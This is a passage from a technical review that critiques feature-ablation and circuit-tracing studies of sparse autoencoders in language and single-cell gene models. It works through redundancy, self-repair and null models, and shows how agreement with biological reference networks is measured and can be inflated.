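Ablating a feature shows whether it is needed while everything else is in place. Suppose features A and B both have an activation of 2, and feature C's activation equals the larger of the two. Removing either A or B leaves C at 2, so the graph has no edge from either one to C, even though removing both would reduce C to 0.

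Munigety concludes that GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. Ablating a name's feature lowered the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 logits (the raw scores a model gives possible next tokens), compared with a normal margin of about 3.7. After Munigety ablated the fifteen most selective features together, the model still got 98% of the prompts right.

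Removing the top ten features together is a weaker test of redundancy than it appears, because they belong to ten different names out of a pool of 16, so a typical prompt loses at most one feature for its own answer. If each ablation lowers the margin by 0.67 logits on its own name's prompts and has no effect elsewhere, removing all ten should lower the average margin by 10/16 × 0.67, or 0.42. The measured fall was 0.39, from 3.71 to 3.32. The separate effects roughly predict the combined result, so it can be explained without assuming that other features compensated. The result also shows that losing one name feature rarely changes the answer. A proper test of redundancy would remove every feature that carries information about the same name.

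Other joint ablations have done far more damage. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) selected features in Gemma-2-2B that were active on at least 90% of a task's prompts, so on every prompt, most of the ablated features were active. In one task, the prompt attached arbitrary labels to groups of words and the model had to supply the right label. Removing nine features of a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing random sets of nine features with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average.

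With a ReLU SAE on the same model and task, ablating the 25 features that met the same criterion left accuracy at 76.5%. We can't infer from this how redundant Gemma-2-2B is, because accuracy after ablation depends on how each SAE divides up the activations.

A network's later layers can also compensate for a loss, an effect interpretability researchers call self-repair. One source of self-repair is normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size. For example, a vector with two perpendicular parts of length 3 and 4 has a total length of 5, so rescaling it to length 1 makes the parts 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher removes the first part before rescaling, the second becomes 1, a quarter larger than it was, even though neither part acts on the other.

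Like BERT, Geneformer normalizes the residual stream itself after each addition, so the later SAEs read rescaled vectors. If a token's 32 active features made equal, orthogonal contributions, removing one would raise the others by about 1.6%. This increase is small, but it has the same sign in every cell, so it could still produce a large d. Since 80% of Geneformer's edges are negative, rescaling can't explain most of the graph, but it could explain some of the positive ones.

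When later layers compensate for an ablation, they can hide edges as well as create them. In Geneformer, ablations affect fewer features in more distant layers. Later layers may restore some of what the ablation removed, or the effect may be diluted by everything else they add. The edge counts are consistent with both explanations.

### Joint ablation in Geneformer

Kendiukhov tested for redundancy in Geneformer by ablating related features together. Each of eight triplets contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11. Seven drew on one pathway each (vesicle transport, mitosis or metabolism), and one mixed DNA damage with mitosis. The experiment covered every combination of the three features in 200 cells and measured the effects at layer 17. For a triplet, the result is the ratio

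R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

and the ratio for a pair has the same form. If d measured effects on a fixed scale, purely additive effects would give a ratio of 1. Kendiukhov reports 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets, and concludes that redundancy deepens as more features are removed.

The preprint credits the pair result to the earlier circuit-tracing study, but that study lists combined ablation as unexplored. The misattribution makes little difference because the pairs within the triplets average 0.75.

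The more serious problem is the denominator of d. Suppose that ablating A lowers a target by 0.4 on average, with a spread of 0.4 across cells, and that ablating B does the same independently. Each ablation has a d of 1 in magnitude. If the effects add, the joint ablation lowers the target by 0.8. But the spreads of independent changes combine as the square root of the sum of squares, giving 0.57, so the joint d is 0.8 / 0.57 = 1.41. The ratio of the joint d to the sum of the individual values is then 1.41 / 2 = 0.71, even though the effects are not redundant.

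For n features, the same calculation gives 1/√n. The effects can differ in size as long as they have the same sign and similar spreads.

| | Pairs | Triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Additive effects, dividing by the spread of the change | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Additive effects, dividing by the spread of the activation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kendiukhov, same pathway | 0.74–0.75 | 0.59 |
| Kendiukhov, mixed pathways | 0.74 | 0.56 |

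So the interpretation depends on which spread the code used. The circuit-tracing procedure stores only the changes, which suggests the first row. The joint-ablation preprint describes d as comparing "clean and ablated activations", which could mean either. If the code used the spread of the change, the ratios are close to what additive effects would produce and are not evidence of redundancy. If it used the spread of the activation, the combined effects are smaller than the sum. The ratio of the mean changes would settle which is true, because it doesn't involve dividing by a spread.

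The mixed triplet is some evidence for the first possibility. If the low ratios came from features of one pathway carrying the same information, we would expect a higher ratio for a triplet that mixes pathways, but its ratio was slightly lower. This is only one triplet, though, and DNA damage and mitosis are closely related.

However, additive effects don't easily explain how little the third feature contributed in some triplets. If the reported contribution is the increase in d, the third of three equal effects of 0.5 would add about 0.16. The mitosis triplets are near this, at 0.16 and 0.18, but those for vesicle transport and metabolism range from 0.006 to 0.07. In those cases, the third feature may have little effect of its own, or the other two may act through it.

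Even a genuine ratio below 1 wouldn't establish redundancy. In the earlier example, where C takes the larger of A and B, ablating either one alone has no effect, but ablating both lowers C by 2. True backups therefore make the combined effect larger than the sum of the separate effects. If C instead takes the smaller of the two, it needs both. Ablating either one then lowers C by 2, and so does ablating both, which gives a ratio of 2/4 = 0.5.

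If a logic gate in Geneformer required several features at once, ablating them together would have a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Kendiukhov instead concludes that Geneformer has no such gates because the combined effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 target measurements. A chain in which the layer-0 feature acts through the layer-5 feature would also make the combined effect smaller than the sum, and such a chain is quite likely when a triplet spans three layers. An activation also can't fall below zero, so two ablations that would each nearly switch off a target can't have double the effect together.

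### What to put in place of the feature

Setting a feature to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in practice. This is less of a concern for SAE features than for neurons, because an SAE feature is usually zero. In Geneformer's SAEs, the average feature is active at only 0.7% of tokens. But ablation can still create an unusual combination, such as a cell with many highly expressed cell-division genes but without the feature that normally accompanies them.

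The main alternatives to zeroing an activation are to replace it with its average over many inputs (mean ablation) or with its value on another input (resampled ablation). For a rare feature, both hardly differ from zeroing. For example, a feature with an activation of 5 at one token in a thousand and zero at the rest has a mean of 0.005.

For a feature that is always on, the choice between zeroing and mean ablation can determine whether there is an edge. Suppose the source varies between 1.8 and 2.2 across cells, and the target equals the source plus 3. Zeroing the source lowers the target by about 2 in every cell, which produces a very large d and shows that the target depends on the source being present. Mean ablation tests whether differences in the source between cells matter to the target. They do here, but replacing the source with its mean changes the target by between −0.2 and +0.2,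 and these changes average to zero, so Kendiukhov's thresholds would miss the edge. A better measure for mean or resampled ablation is the slope of the target's change against the source's change, which is exactly 1 in this example.

The measured effect of removing a feature can also depend on the activations it is removed from. Hoang and colleagues measured single-feature effects by running the model from the SAE's reconstruction, with and without the feature. Kendiukhov subtracted the feature from the original activations. Both methods remove the same vector, but the later layers aren't linear, so the effects can differ.

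### Edges that the target's SAE creates

The toy case in the background section shows how an SAE can reverse the sign of an effect. Ablating feature 4 turns the vector (3.4, −3.7, 4) into (0.4, 0.3, 4). Suppose the next layer passes this vector on unchanged and its SAE has the same four features. Feature 1's score falls from 3.4 to 0.4, but its activation rises from 0 to 0.4 because feature 4's score falls from 5 to 0, which puts feature 1 among the top two. Under Kendiukhov's convention, this positive change means that feature 4 normally suppresses feature 1, even though feature 1's score was 8.5 times as high with feature 4 in place.

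Such replacements can produce unequal numbers of negative and positive edges, because the feature that enters the top 32 may differ from cell to cell and fail the consistency rule. A researcher could find edges that exist only because of the selection by comparing the scores before TopK. If a target's activation and its score move in opposite directions, the edge's sign is an artefact of the selection.

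### The same feature in other contexts

An edge averages a feature's effect over a particular set of inputs, and that effect can vary a lot within the set. Hoang and colleagues removed single features from Gemma-2-2B in up to 64 prompts each and compared the resulting changes in the model's logits. Of 239 features linked to tasks such as copying and following rules given in the prompt, only three pushed the logits in a consistent direction. Of 10,632 features that were linked to facts about cities and had enough data to analyse, 25 did.

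Many features received no clear classification (159 of the 239 in the first group), so these figures don't show that all the others have several distinct effects. A single direction across the whole vocabulary is also a stricter requirement than an edge, which needs only one target to respond consistently. But the result does suggest that an influence graph will miss features whose targets vary with context. A feature that helps to copy a word affects "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. In a gene model, a feature that passes on whichever gene is unusually active would have different targets in different cells. It could be important and still have few edges, because no single target would respond in 70% of the cells.

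Changing the cells can also change an edge's strength. Using the same SAEs, Kendiukhov found that the edge between the two DNA damage features weakened from −3.84 in K562 cells to −1.30 in cells from healthy tissue. The average number of edges at layer 5 per layer-0 source fell from 236 to 75. Kendiukhov attributes the sparser graph to a mismatch between the healthy cells and those used to select the features. However, the healthy sample contains 88 cell types, while K562 is a single cell line. Changes tend to vary more in a more diverse sample, which reduces the magnitude of d even if the mean change stays the same.

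In GPT-2 small, Munigety reworded the prompts and found that the name features were still strongly active, but that ablating them had an average effect of only 0.42 logits. Munigety compares this with 0.89 for the original wording and concludes that the effect fell by half. An earlier experiment in the same preprint, also with the original wording, gave 0.67, and measured from that figure the fall is 37%. The effect of the feature for "Sid" was 0.34 in one experiment with the original wording and 0.85 in the other, so the estimates for single features are quite noisy. The average fall is probably real, and it means that a feature can still detect something well while having less influence on the model's output.

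### The same model with another dictionary

An edge also depends on the SAEs at its two ends. Kendiukhov repeated the experiment with the same Geneformer model and the same 200 K562 cells, but with SAEs trained on a mixture of K562 and healthy cells. At most pairs of layers, each source feature had 18% to 21% more edges. The largest hubs were features for histone modification and RNA processing, whereas the largest hub with the original SAEs was a Golgi feature. Part of this change may come from the selection of source features, because Kendiukhov chose the 30 best-labelled features per layer separately for each set of SAEs.

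Dictionaries are hard to compare because it is often unclear which of their features correspond. Cho and colleagues avoided much of this problem by studying features that respond to a single word and its variants. They ablated 26,594 of the 3.9 million features in their dataset, which covers six language models. In 178 of 208 layer-by-layer tests, removing one of these features lowered the logit of its own word significantly more than removing other features of similar strength did. This is good evidence that SAE features can have specific effects.

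The size of the effect varied with the SAE. On Gemma-3-1B, the result was significant at 18 of 25 layers with BatchTopK SAEs, but at only 9 of 26 with GemmaScope, a set of SAEs that Google released. When Cho and colleagues ablated features and read predictions from the same layer, 68% of the BatchTopK features' words stayed close to their previous rank, compared with 91% for GemmaScope. A high figure means the rest of the layer's activations still carry the word.

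The paper's most striking contrast is with LlamaScope, another public set of SAEs, where the figure is 96% to 98%. Cho and colleagues tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and the other SAEs on different models, so the contrast could come from the models, although the abstract presents it as a difference on the same base model. The fairest comparison matched 627 words between BatchTopK and GemmaScope SAEs on the same Gemma models. BatchTopK features had moderately larger effects on later layers and slightly larger effects on the output. The BatchTopK SAEs also had twice as many features per layer, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

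The features an SAE learns can depend even on the random seed used in training. Cho and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose titled *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. To test an influence graph for this, one could train a second set of SAEs from a different seed, match the features by direction, and repeat the ablations. Edges that reappear between matched features would be less likely to be artifacts of one dictionary. Kendiukhov's exhaustive run needed only a laptop, so this test would be practical for a single source layer.

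## How agreement with a reference network is measured

An influence edge joins two features, each a direction in a model's residual stream. To compare these edges with a reference network of genes, proteins or words, a researcher first has to decide which entries in the network each feature corresponds to. This decision affects every later result, and if the matching is loose enough, almost any graph will appear to agree with the reference.

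### Matching a feature to an entry

The labels that Kendiukhov gives to gene-model features come from Fisher's exact test, which works as follows. Suppose there are 20,000 genes, of which 200 belong to a set called "DNA repair", and four of a feature's top 20 genes are in that set:

| | In the set | Not in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 genes | 4 | 16 |
| All other genes | 196 | 19,784 |

One gene in a hundred belongs to the set, so 20 random genes would include 0.2 of its members on average. The probability of drawing four or more is about 0.00004, so the feature gets the label. The probability of drawing three or more is about 0.001, which is weak evidence when many sets are tested, because 5,000 sets of this size would produce about five such overlaps by chance. Kendiukhov corrects for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false labels to 5% of those assigned.

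The probability also depends on which genes could have been drawn. A gene that is never active in the cells can't reach the top 20. If only 5,000 genes are active and 150 of them are DNA repair genes, the probability of drawing four or more DNA repair genes rises over 60-fold, to 0.0026. Counting inactive genes as possible draws therefore makes labels look more specific than they are.

Fisher's test accounts for the size of the gene set. With a broad set of 2,000 genes, a feature would need eight of its top 20 genes in the set to get the probability below 0.001. But the test doesn't correct for how many features end up with the same label. If 30% of features have the label "regulation of gene expression", 9% of random feature pairs will share it.

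Long lists of labels cause more trouble. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common labels and each feature's labels are a random selection:

| Labels on the source | Labels on the target | Pairs sharing at least one label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 8 | 8 | 6% |
| 100 | 8 | 57% |

Kendiukhov chose source features for their rich labels, and some have far more terms than the average of nearly eight. The two features joined by a Geneformer edge can share as many as 142 terms, so some source features must have at least that many. Kendiukhov reports that 52.9% of edges with labels at both ends have a term in common, and considers this far above chance because there are thousands of possible terms.

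The chance level has to be calculated from the actual lists of labels, because the number of possible terms is not enough to establish it. With 5,000 equally common labels, the last row of the table would fall to 15%, but some real labels are much more common than others. Databases also overlap, so a feature that matches the cell cycle in KEGG will probably match it in Reactome too.

### Four criteria for agreement

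After matching the features, a researcher can ask for four kinds of agreement, roughly in order of strictness:

- **Shared term:** the source and target have at least one label in common.
- **Link:** the reference network connects an entry for the source with an entry for the target, in either direction.
- **Direction:** the link runs from the source's entry to the target's.
- **Sign:** the link also has the same effect as the edge, either activation or repression.

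Measured agreement depends heavily on the criterion. About half of Kendiukhov's edges connect features that share a term, but only 0.15% of the gene pairs derived from those edges appear in TRRUST or among STRING's high-confidence links. Kendiukhov derived the pairs by combining each of the source feature's top ten genes with each of the target's, so one edge can yield 100 pairs, most of which nobody would expect to find in a database.

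The shared-term criterion is the easiest to meet without any computation in the model, since two copies of the same feature will meet it. The link criterion is harder to meet, but a correct edge can fail it because TRRUST aims to list direct regulation, while ablation measures total effects. If gene A regulates B and B regulates C, ablating a feature for A may well affect a feature for C, and the comparison would count this edge as wrong.

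Kendiukhov (2026) found in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* that only 58% of TRRUST's pairs specify activation or repression, so the sign criterion can't be applied to the rest.

### Scoring a small graph

Here is an invented example with four source features (P, Q, R and S) and five later features (V, W, X, Y and Z), which make 20 possible pairs. The reference network links five of these pairs, and ablation finds six edges:

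| Rank by size of d | Edge | d | Shared term? | Reference network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P → V | −1.9 | yes | P activates V |
| 2 | P → W | −1.5 | yes | no link |
| 3 | Q → W | −1.2 | yes | W activates Q |
| 4 | R → X | −0.9 | yes | R represses X |
| 5 | S → Y | −0.7 | yes | no link |
| 6 | Q → Z | +0.6 | no | no link |

A negative d means the source normally supports the target, so it corresponds to activation. The edge from P to V therefore meets all four criteria. The edge from Q to W has a link in the opposite direction, and the edge from R to X has the wrong sign.

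To calculate what chance would give, suppose that 14 of the 20 pairs share a term. Of the five links, three run from a source to a later feature, and two of those three are activations. If the same six edges, with their signs, fell on random pairs, the expected counts would be:

| Criterion | Edges that meet it | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Shared term | 5 | 4.2 |
| Link | 3 | 1.5 |
| Link in the same direction | 2 | 0.9 |
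| Same direction and sign | 1 | 0.55 |

The highest score, five out of six, is the one closest to chance.

Several standard measures summarize the agreement on links:

- **Precision** is the share of edges that have a link, here 3/6 or 50%. Random edges would average 25%, because five of the 20 pairs have a link.
- **Recall** is the share of links that the graph finds, here 3/5 or 60%.
- **The odds ratio** compares the odds of a link among edges with the odds among other pairs. The edges have three links and three non-links, and the other 14 pairs have two links and 12 non-links. The ratio is (3/3) / (2/12) = 6, compared with 1 if edges and links were unrelated.

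An odds ratio of 6 is inconclusive for a graph this small, because six edges chosen at random would include at least three reference links 13% of the time.

These measures depend on the threshold for drawing an edge. The area under the precision-recall curve avoids this by ranking every pair, including those with no edge, from the largest effect to the smallest. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each rank where a link appears. If the five links are at ranks 1, 3, 4, 10 and 16, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/10 and 5/16, and the average is 0.63. A random ranking of these 20 pairs would average 0.35. In a much longer list, the chance value would approach the share of pairs with a link, here 0.25.

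Many papers instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen link ranks above a randomly chosen non-link, so a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. In the example it is 56/75, or about 0.75.

When links are rare, AUROC can be high even though precision is poor. Suppose that 1,000 of a million pairs are linked, and that a cut-off in the ranking keeps half of the linked pairs and 1% of the unlinked ones. The resulting graph has 500 correct edges and 9,990 incorrect ones, so its precision is under 5%.

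The measures can move in opposite directions. Kendiukhov scored scGPT's attention weights against TRRUST using 200, 1,000 and 3,000 cells. Going from 200 to 1,000 cells lowered the F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of the top-ranked pairs in all nine runs. But AUROC rose from 0.86 with 200 cells to 0.93 with 3,000. Whether more cells helped depends on whether the user wants a short list of regulatory links or a ranking of every pair.

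Sign accuracy is the share of matches whose sign is correct. In the example it is 1/2, counting only the two links that run in the same direction as the edge. The chance level is often not 50%. If a share p of the edges is negative and a share q of the reference effects consists of decreases, unrelated signs agree with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Kendiukhov compares a sign accuracy of 56.4% in a CRISPRi experiment with a chance level of 50%. About three-quarters of the edges in the four graphs are negative. If 62% of the measured responses in the cells were decreases, the signs would agree about 56% of the time even if they were unrelated. The shares of negative edges and decreases among the tested gene pairs could be different, but they need to be known before the 6.4 points above 50% count as evidence.

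The 282,250 tested gene pairs also provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would, because pairs derived from one edge all have the same sign, and pairs with the same knocked-down gene all depend on one experiment. A fairer significance test would resample the 599 knocked-down genes instead of treating every pair as independent.

### What each null model rules out

A null model keeps some properties of the comparison and randomizes the rest. If the randomized version agrees with the reference as well as the real graph does, the properties it kept are enough to explain the agreement.

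Shuffling labels tests whether agreement comes from common labels or long label lists. The researcher keeps the graph fixed, moves whole lists of labels between features and counts the matches again. Within each layer, source features and target features have to be shuffled separately, because otherwise sources chosen for their long lists would receive short ones.

For the invented set of 1,000 labels in the earlier table, shuffling across all features would give about 6% agreement, so an observed 53% would look like a nearly ninefold enrichment. A shuffle that keeps the long lists with the sources would give 57%, and the enrichment would disappear. The result can therefore depend on how the shuffle is done.

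Label shuffling doesn't rule out that hubs, which both the influence graph and the reference network have, inflate the number of matches. If the influence graph's hubs happen to correspond to genes with many recorded links, the graph will produce many matches even if its individual edges are wrong.

Degree-preserving rewiring tests this explanation. It picks two edges, such as A → X and B → Y, and swaps their targets to give A → Y and B → X. After many swaps, every feature still has the same number of incoming and outgoing edges, but the pairings are random. Both edges in a swap should connect the same two layers, so that the number of layers each edge spans also stays the same.

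Kendiukhov scored correlations between genes in brain tissue against TRRUST and got an AUROC of 0.76, which was 6.9 standard deviations above the result with shuffled labels. A null that preserved the number of links per gene gave 0.69, so nearly three-quarters of the margin over 0.5 came from differences in how many links each gene had. For 18 transcription factors scored separately, the average excess over this null was 0.035 with a spread of 0.20, too noisy to distinguish from zero.

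Some features may also respond to almost any ablation because they are often active or easily disturbed. To test this, a researcher can pair each target with a control feature from the same layer that has a similar activation frequency, activation strength and number of labels, but no edge from the source. If the controls match the reference network as often as the real targets do, the edges contain no extra information about that network.

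Co-activation is an especially important baseline because Kendiukhov's labels come from activations. Two features that are active on the same genes will have similar top-20 lists and therefore similar labels, whether or not one affects the other. The usual measure of co-activation is pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log₂ [P(both active) / (P(first active) × P(second active))]

If two features are each active on 1% of tokens and both are active on 0.2%, they occur together 20 times as often as they would if they were independent, and their PMI is 4.3. A researcher could rank pairs by PMI, keep as many pairs as there are influence edges in the same layers, and compare each set with the reference network. If the PMI pairs agree with it as well as the influence edges do, ablation has added nothing to the agreement.

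Kendiukhov's comparison of ablation and co-activation targets can't replace this test, because the two graphs share no source features and therefore have no individual edges to compare.

### Models and dictionaries with random weights

A model with random weights has learned nothing. If its features get labels as good as the trained model's, and its influence graph agrees with a reference network just as well, the agreement must come from the data, the architecture or the matching procedure.

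Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control for feature labels. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs on several versions of each:

- the normal trained model
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
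- a model with random weights but trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input)
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding.

A language model described 100 features from each SAE, based on the inputs that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the feature. In many settings, the features of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained model. Only the version with noise embeddings scored near chance. The gap between trained and random models narrowed as model size increased.

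Random layers preserve some information about which token came in, so they can still produce features that are easy to describe, such as one that is active only on the word "Tuesday". Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Most features in the random models were active on only one or a few tokens at every layer, while the spread in the trained models increased in later layers, which is consistent with more abstract features.

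This spread would be worth reporting for gene models too, where each token is a gene. But for influence graphs, the most useful of these controls is the model with trained embeddings and random layers. Genes with related functions can have similar embeddings, and the residual stream carries them forward even through random layers. Such a model could have features with biological labels and edges between copies of the same feature. Comparing its graph with the trained model's would show how much agreement depends on what the layers learned. None of Kendiukhov's four circuit-tracing experiments includes this control.

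Even with a trained model, the dictionary might contribute little. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. One version fixed the decoder's feature directions, and another fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. A third let the decoder directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher.

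| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version, "Soft-Frozen Decoder", is less random than its name suggests, though the similarity is striking. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a learned direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning.

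Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. TopK, the type Kendiukhov uses, did best but recovered only 43%. It recovered 99.9% when all features were equally common, so the failure depends on the data. The 43% figure is more relevant to real models, because their features vary widely in frequency.

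The corresponding control for an influence graph is to ablate features from a restricted SAE and label them with the same procedure. If the resulting graph matches the reference network as well as the original graph does, the agreement is no reason to prefer the trained dictionary.

### Missing links and well-studied genes

A reference network contains only the links that people have found and recorded, so two genes with no link between them may be unrelated, or nobody may have tested them.

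Precision is hard to interpret when the reference database is incomplete. If a database contains a random tenth of all true relations, a perfect graph will have a precision of only 10%. The precision expected by chance also falls to a tenth of its true value, so the ratio of observed to expected matches is still roughly right. When the gaps are random, this ratio, called enrichment over chance, is therefore more informative than precision.

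Gaps in a real database are concentrated among less-studied genes, because researchers publish more about some genes than others. Suppose that one gene in ten is well studied, so about 1% of all pairs consist of two well-studied genes. Suppose also that the database links 10% of those pairs and 0.1% of the rest, or about 0.2% overall. If a graph's edges are drawn at random, half from the well-studied pairs and half from the rest, about 5% of them will match the database. That is 25 times the overall rate, even though the graph contains no information about which genes belong together.

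Degree-preserving rewiring removes much, but not all, of this effect. In the example, rewired graphs would match about 3% of the time because well-studied genes keep their many edges, and the original graph would still appear to match more often than chance. A better null would swap edges only between genes with similar amounts of published research.

Links missing from the reference network can also make mistakes look like discoveries. Kendiukhov built a network of "known" relations by joining Gene Ontology terms that share at least three genes. Of the edges with Gene Ontology labels at both ends, 80.5% had no matching link in this network. The preprint presents these edges as candidate discoveries, but wrong edges would also have no matching link.

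Three of the leading "novel" relations are listed with 20, 43 and 22 shared genes, which should make them known under the preprint's rule. These counts may refer to genes shared by the features instead of the terms, but the preprint doesn't explain the difference.

### Lessons from gene-network inference

Biologists faced this measurement problem long before sparse autoencoders existed. In gene-network inference, researchers try to infer from expression data which genes regulate which, and they have usually scored their methods against incomplete reference networks.

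*Wisdom of crowds for robust gene network inference* (Marbach et al., 2012) describes the results of the DREAM5 challenge, which compared more than 30 methods on data from two bacteria, yeast and a simulated network. The assessment was blind, so participants couldn't adjust their methods to the answers. No method was best on every dataset, and combining the methods' predictions gave more reliable results. Someone who compares an influence graph with several databases, label rules and thresholds could similarly fix these choices before seeing the scores.

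Marbach and colleagues also tested 53 predicted interactions in *E. coli* that nobody had observed. The experiments supported 23 of them (43%), but a comparison with the existing database would have counted all 53 as errors. These were high-confidence predictions from a combination of methods, so the 43% figure can't be applied to unmatched edges in general.

In the BEELINE study, *Benchmarking algorithms for gene regulatory network inference from single-cell transcriptomic data* (2020), Pratapa and colleagues made a similar comparison for single-cell data. They tested 12 algorithms on synthetic networks, published models of real gene circuits and experimental data. The areas under the precision-recall curve were moderate, and the algorithms recovered the synthetic networks better than the published circuits. Success on a simple synthetic network therefore doesn't show that a method will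 work on a realistic one.

Perturbation experiments avoid some of the gaps in curated databases because they measure how thousands of genes respond when one is turned down. Like feature ablation, they measure total effects. But comparisons with them need strong baselines, as Kendiukhov showed using the K562 CRISPRi screen. For each of 151 knocked-down genes, Kendiukhov ranked other genes by their correlation with it in 2,000 untreated cells, then checked how well the ranking identified the genes that responded to the knockdown.

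Correlation achieved an AUROC of 0.70. Ranking the genes by how much their expression varied between cells achieved 0.88, even though that ranking is the same whichever gene is turned down. Some genes respond to many perturbations, and a list of those genes is enough to score well. When Kendiukhov combined variance with mean expression and the share of cells in which a gene is undetected, adding correlation did not improve the prediction.

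Matching genes by their expression statistics reveals the same problem. In RPE1 cells, a line from the human retina, correlation had an AUROC of 0.66, which fell to 0.56 when Kendiukhov compared responding genes only with non-responding genes that had similar statistics.

An influence graph needs a baseline that ranks target features by how many sources affect them, regardless of which ones. In Geneformer, the most responsive layer-16 features each changed after the ablation of 88 to 93 of the 120 source features. If this baseline matches a reference network as well as the graph does, the individual edges add no information about which features belong together.

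## Gene models tested against biological databases

Kendiukhov compared four influence graphs with biological databases and concluded that, at the level of biological processes, the graph is "a reliable map of biology". The main evidence is that many edges join features that share a database term, and that two different models produce many of the same links between processes. The graphs did much worse when tested against experiments on individual genes.

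Kendiukhov is the only author of these studies, all of them are preprints, and no other group appears to have repeated the comparison. Other researchers have studied what features represent in the same kind of model, but most of the disputed claims are about the edges between features. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) proposed a way of interpreting the features. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, which covers Geneformer, scGPT and a third model, found features for technical signals in the data as well as biological ones.

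### Shared database terms

Kendiukhov reports these shares of edges whose two features have at least one term in common:

| Model and SAEs | Input cells | Edges with a shared term |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer, SAEs trained on K562 cells | K562 | 52.9% |
| scGPT, SAEs trained on healthy tissue | healthy tissue | 53.0% |
| Geneformer, SAEs trained on both | K562 | 68.8% |
| Geneformer, SAEs trained on both | healthy tissue | 68.5% |

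Only edges with labels at both ends count. In the first row, 31,176 of the 52,116 reported edges qualified, and the two ends shared a term in 16,507 of those.

Neither the preprint nor its supplement gives the rate at which features would share a term by chance. If all terms were equally common and each target had eight, a source with 9% of the terms would share at least one with 53% of randomly chosen targets. With 1,500 possible terms, 9% is 135. Some published edges join features that share 142 or 161 terms, so chance could account for much, and possibly all, of the 53%.

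The terms also contain little information about regulation. In the Kendiukhov atlas of Geneformer features, Gene Ontology and Reactome supply about 88% of the matches between features and terms, while TRRUST supplies less than 1%. A shared term usually means that the two features' top genes take part in the same process or pathway, which is not evidence that one regulates the other.

The last two rows of the table are the most informative because they use the same SAEs on different cells. Ablations in healthy cells produced far fewer edges (about a third as many between layers 0 and 5), but the share with a common term barely changed. Kendiukhov concludes that the share is a property of the SAE's dictionary, not of the cells. This is probably right, but it makes the share much weaker evidence about the edges. If most of the edges can disappear with little effect on the share, perhaps any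 selection of feature pairs from this dictionary would give about 69%.

Geneformer and scGPT both have a figure of about 53%, which Kendiukhov calls a "universal constant", but Geneformer's figure is 69% with SAEs trained on more varied cells. The preprint attributes the increase to the cleaner features that SAEs learn from more varied cells. However, scGPT's SAEs were also trained on varied healthy tissue, and its figure is still 53%. The mixed Geneformer SAEs cover only four layers and were used with a new selection of source features, so either difference could explain the increase.

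Copies of the same feature at different layers would share terms, but the Kendiukhov atlas has some evidence that near-identical copies can explain only a small part of the 53%. Only 114 of the 4,608 features at Geneformer's first layer have a close match at the next layer (a cosine similarity above 0.7), and the few first-layer features that persist for four layers or more rarely have labels. Partial copies are harder to rule out. If a target's direction had a similarity of 0.3 to the source's, removing the source would still weaken the target in every cell, and a consistent change is enough to produce a large d even if the change is small.

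Comparing the targets with similar features that did not respond to the ablation would show how much of the 53% depends on the edges. This would take little work because it needs no new ablations.

### Labels that do not fit the cells

Some of the edges with the most shared terms have labels that make little sense for the cells in the experiment. A first-layer Geneformer feature called "Nervous System Development" is the source in seven of the ten edges with the most shared terms. Its targets have labels for protein breakdown and transport inside the cell, and Kendiukhov links them to neurons' dependence on protein quality control. But the input was K562 leukaemia cells. Similarly, one of scGPT's largest hubs is called "Heart Development", although its input cells came from the immune system, kidney and lung.

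Another example is the fifth-largest hub in the exhaustive layer-5 run, which is labeled "Herpes simplex infection" even though the cells were ordinary K562 controls. Most likely, these features respond to genes with general roles that the databases list under such headings. Two features can then share more than a hundred terms even if none describes what the features do in these cells.

Significant labels are also fairly easy to obtain. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* describes an SAE trained on AIDO.Cell, another transformer for single-cell data. About 64% of the SAE's features had a significant Gene Ontology term, but so did about 34% of the model's raw activations, the mixed signals that SAEs are supposed to separate.

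Having a label is also a poor predictor of how connected a feature is. The 20 largest hubs in layer 5 lack labels about as often as other features, and Kendiukhov found that the 100 largest are not significantly more likely to have labels.

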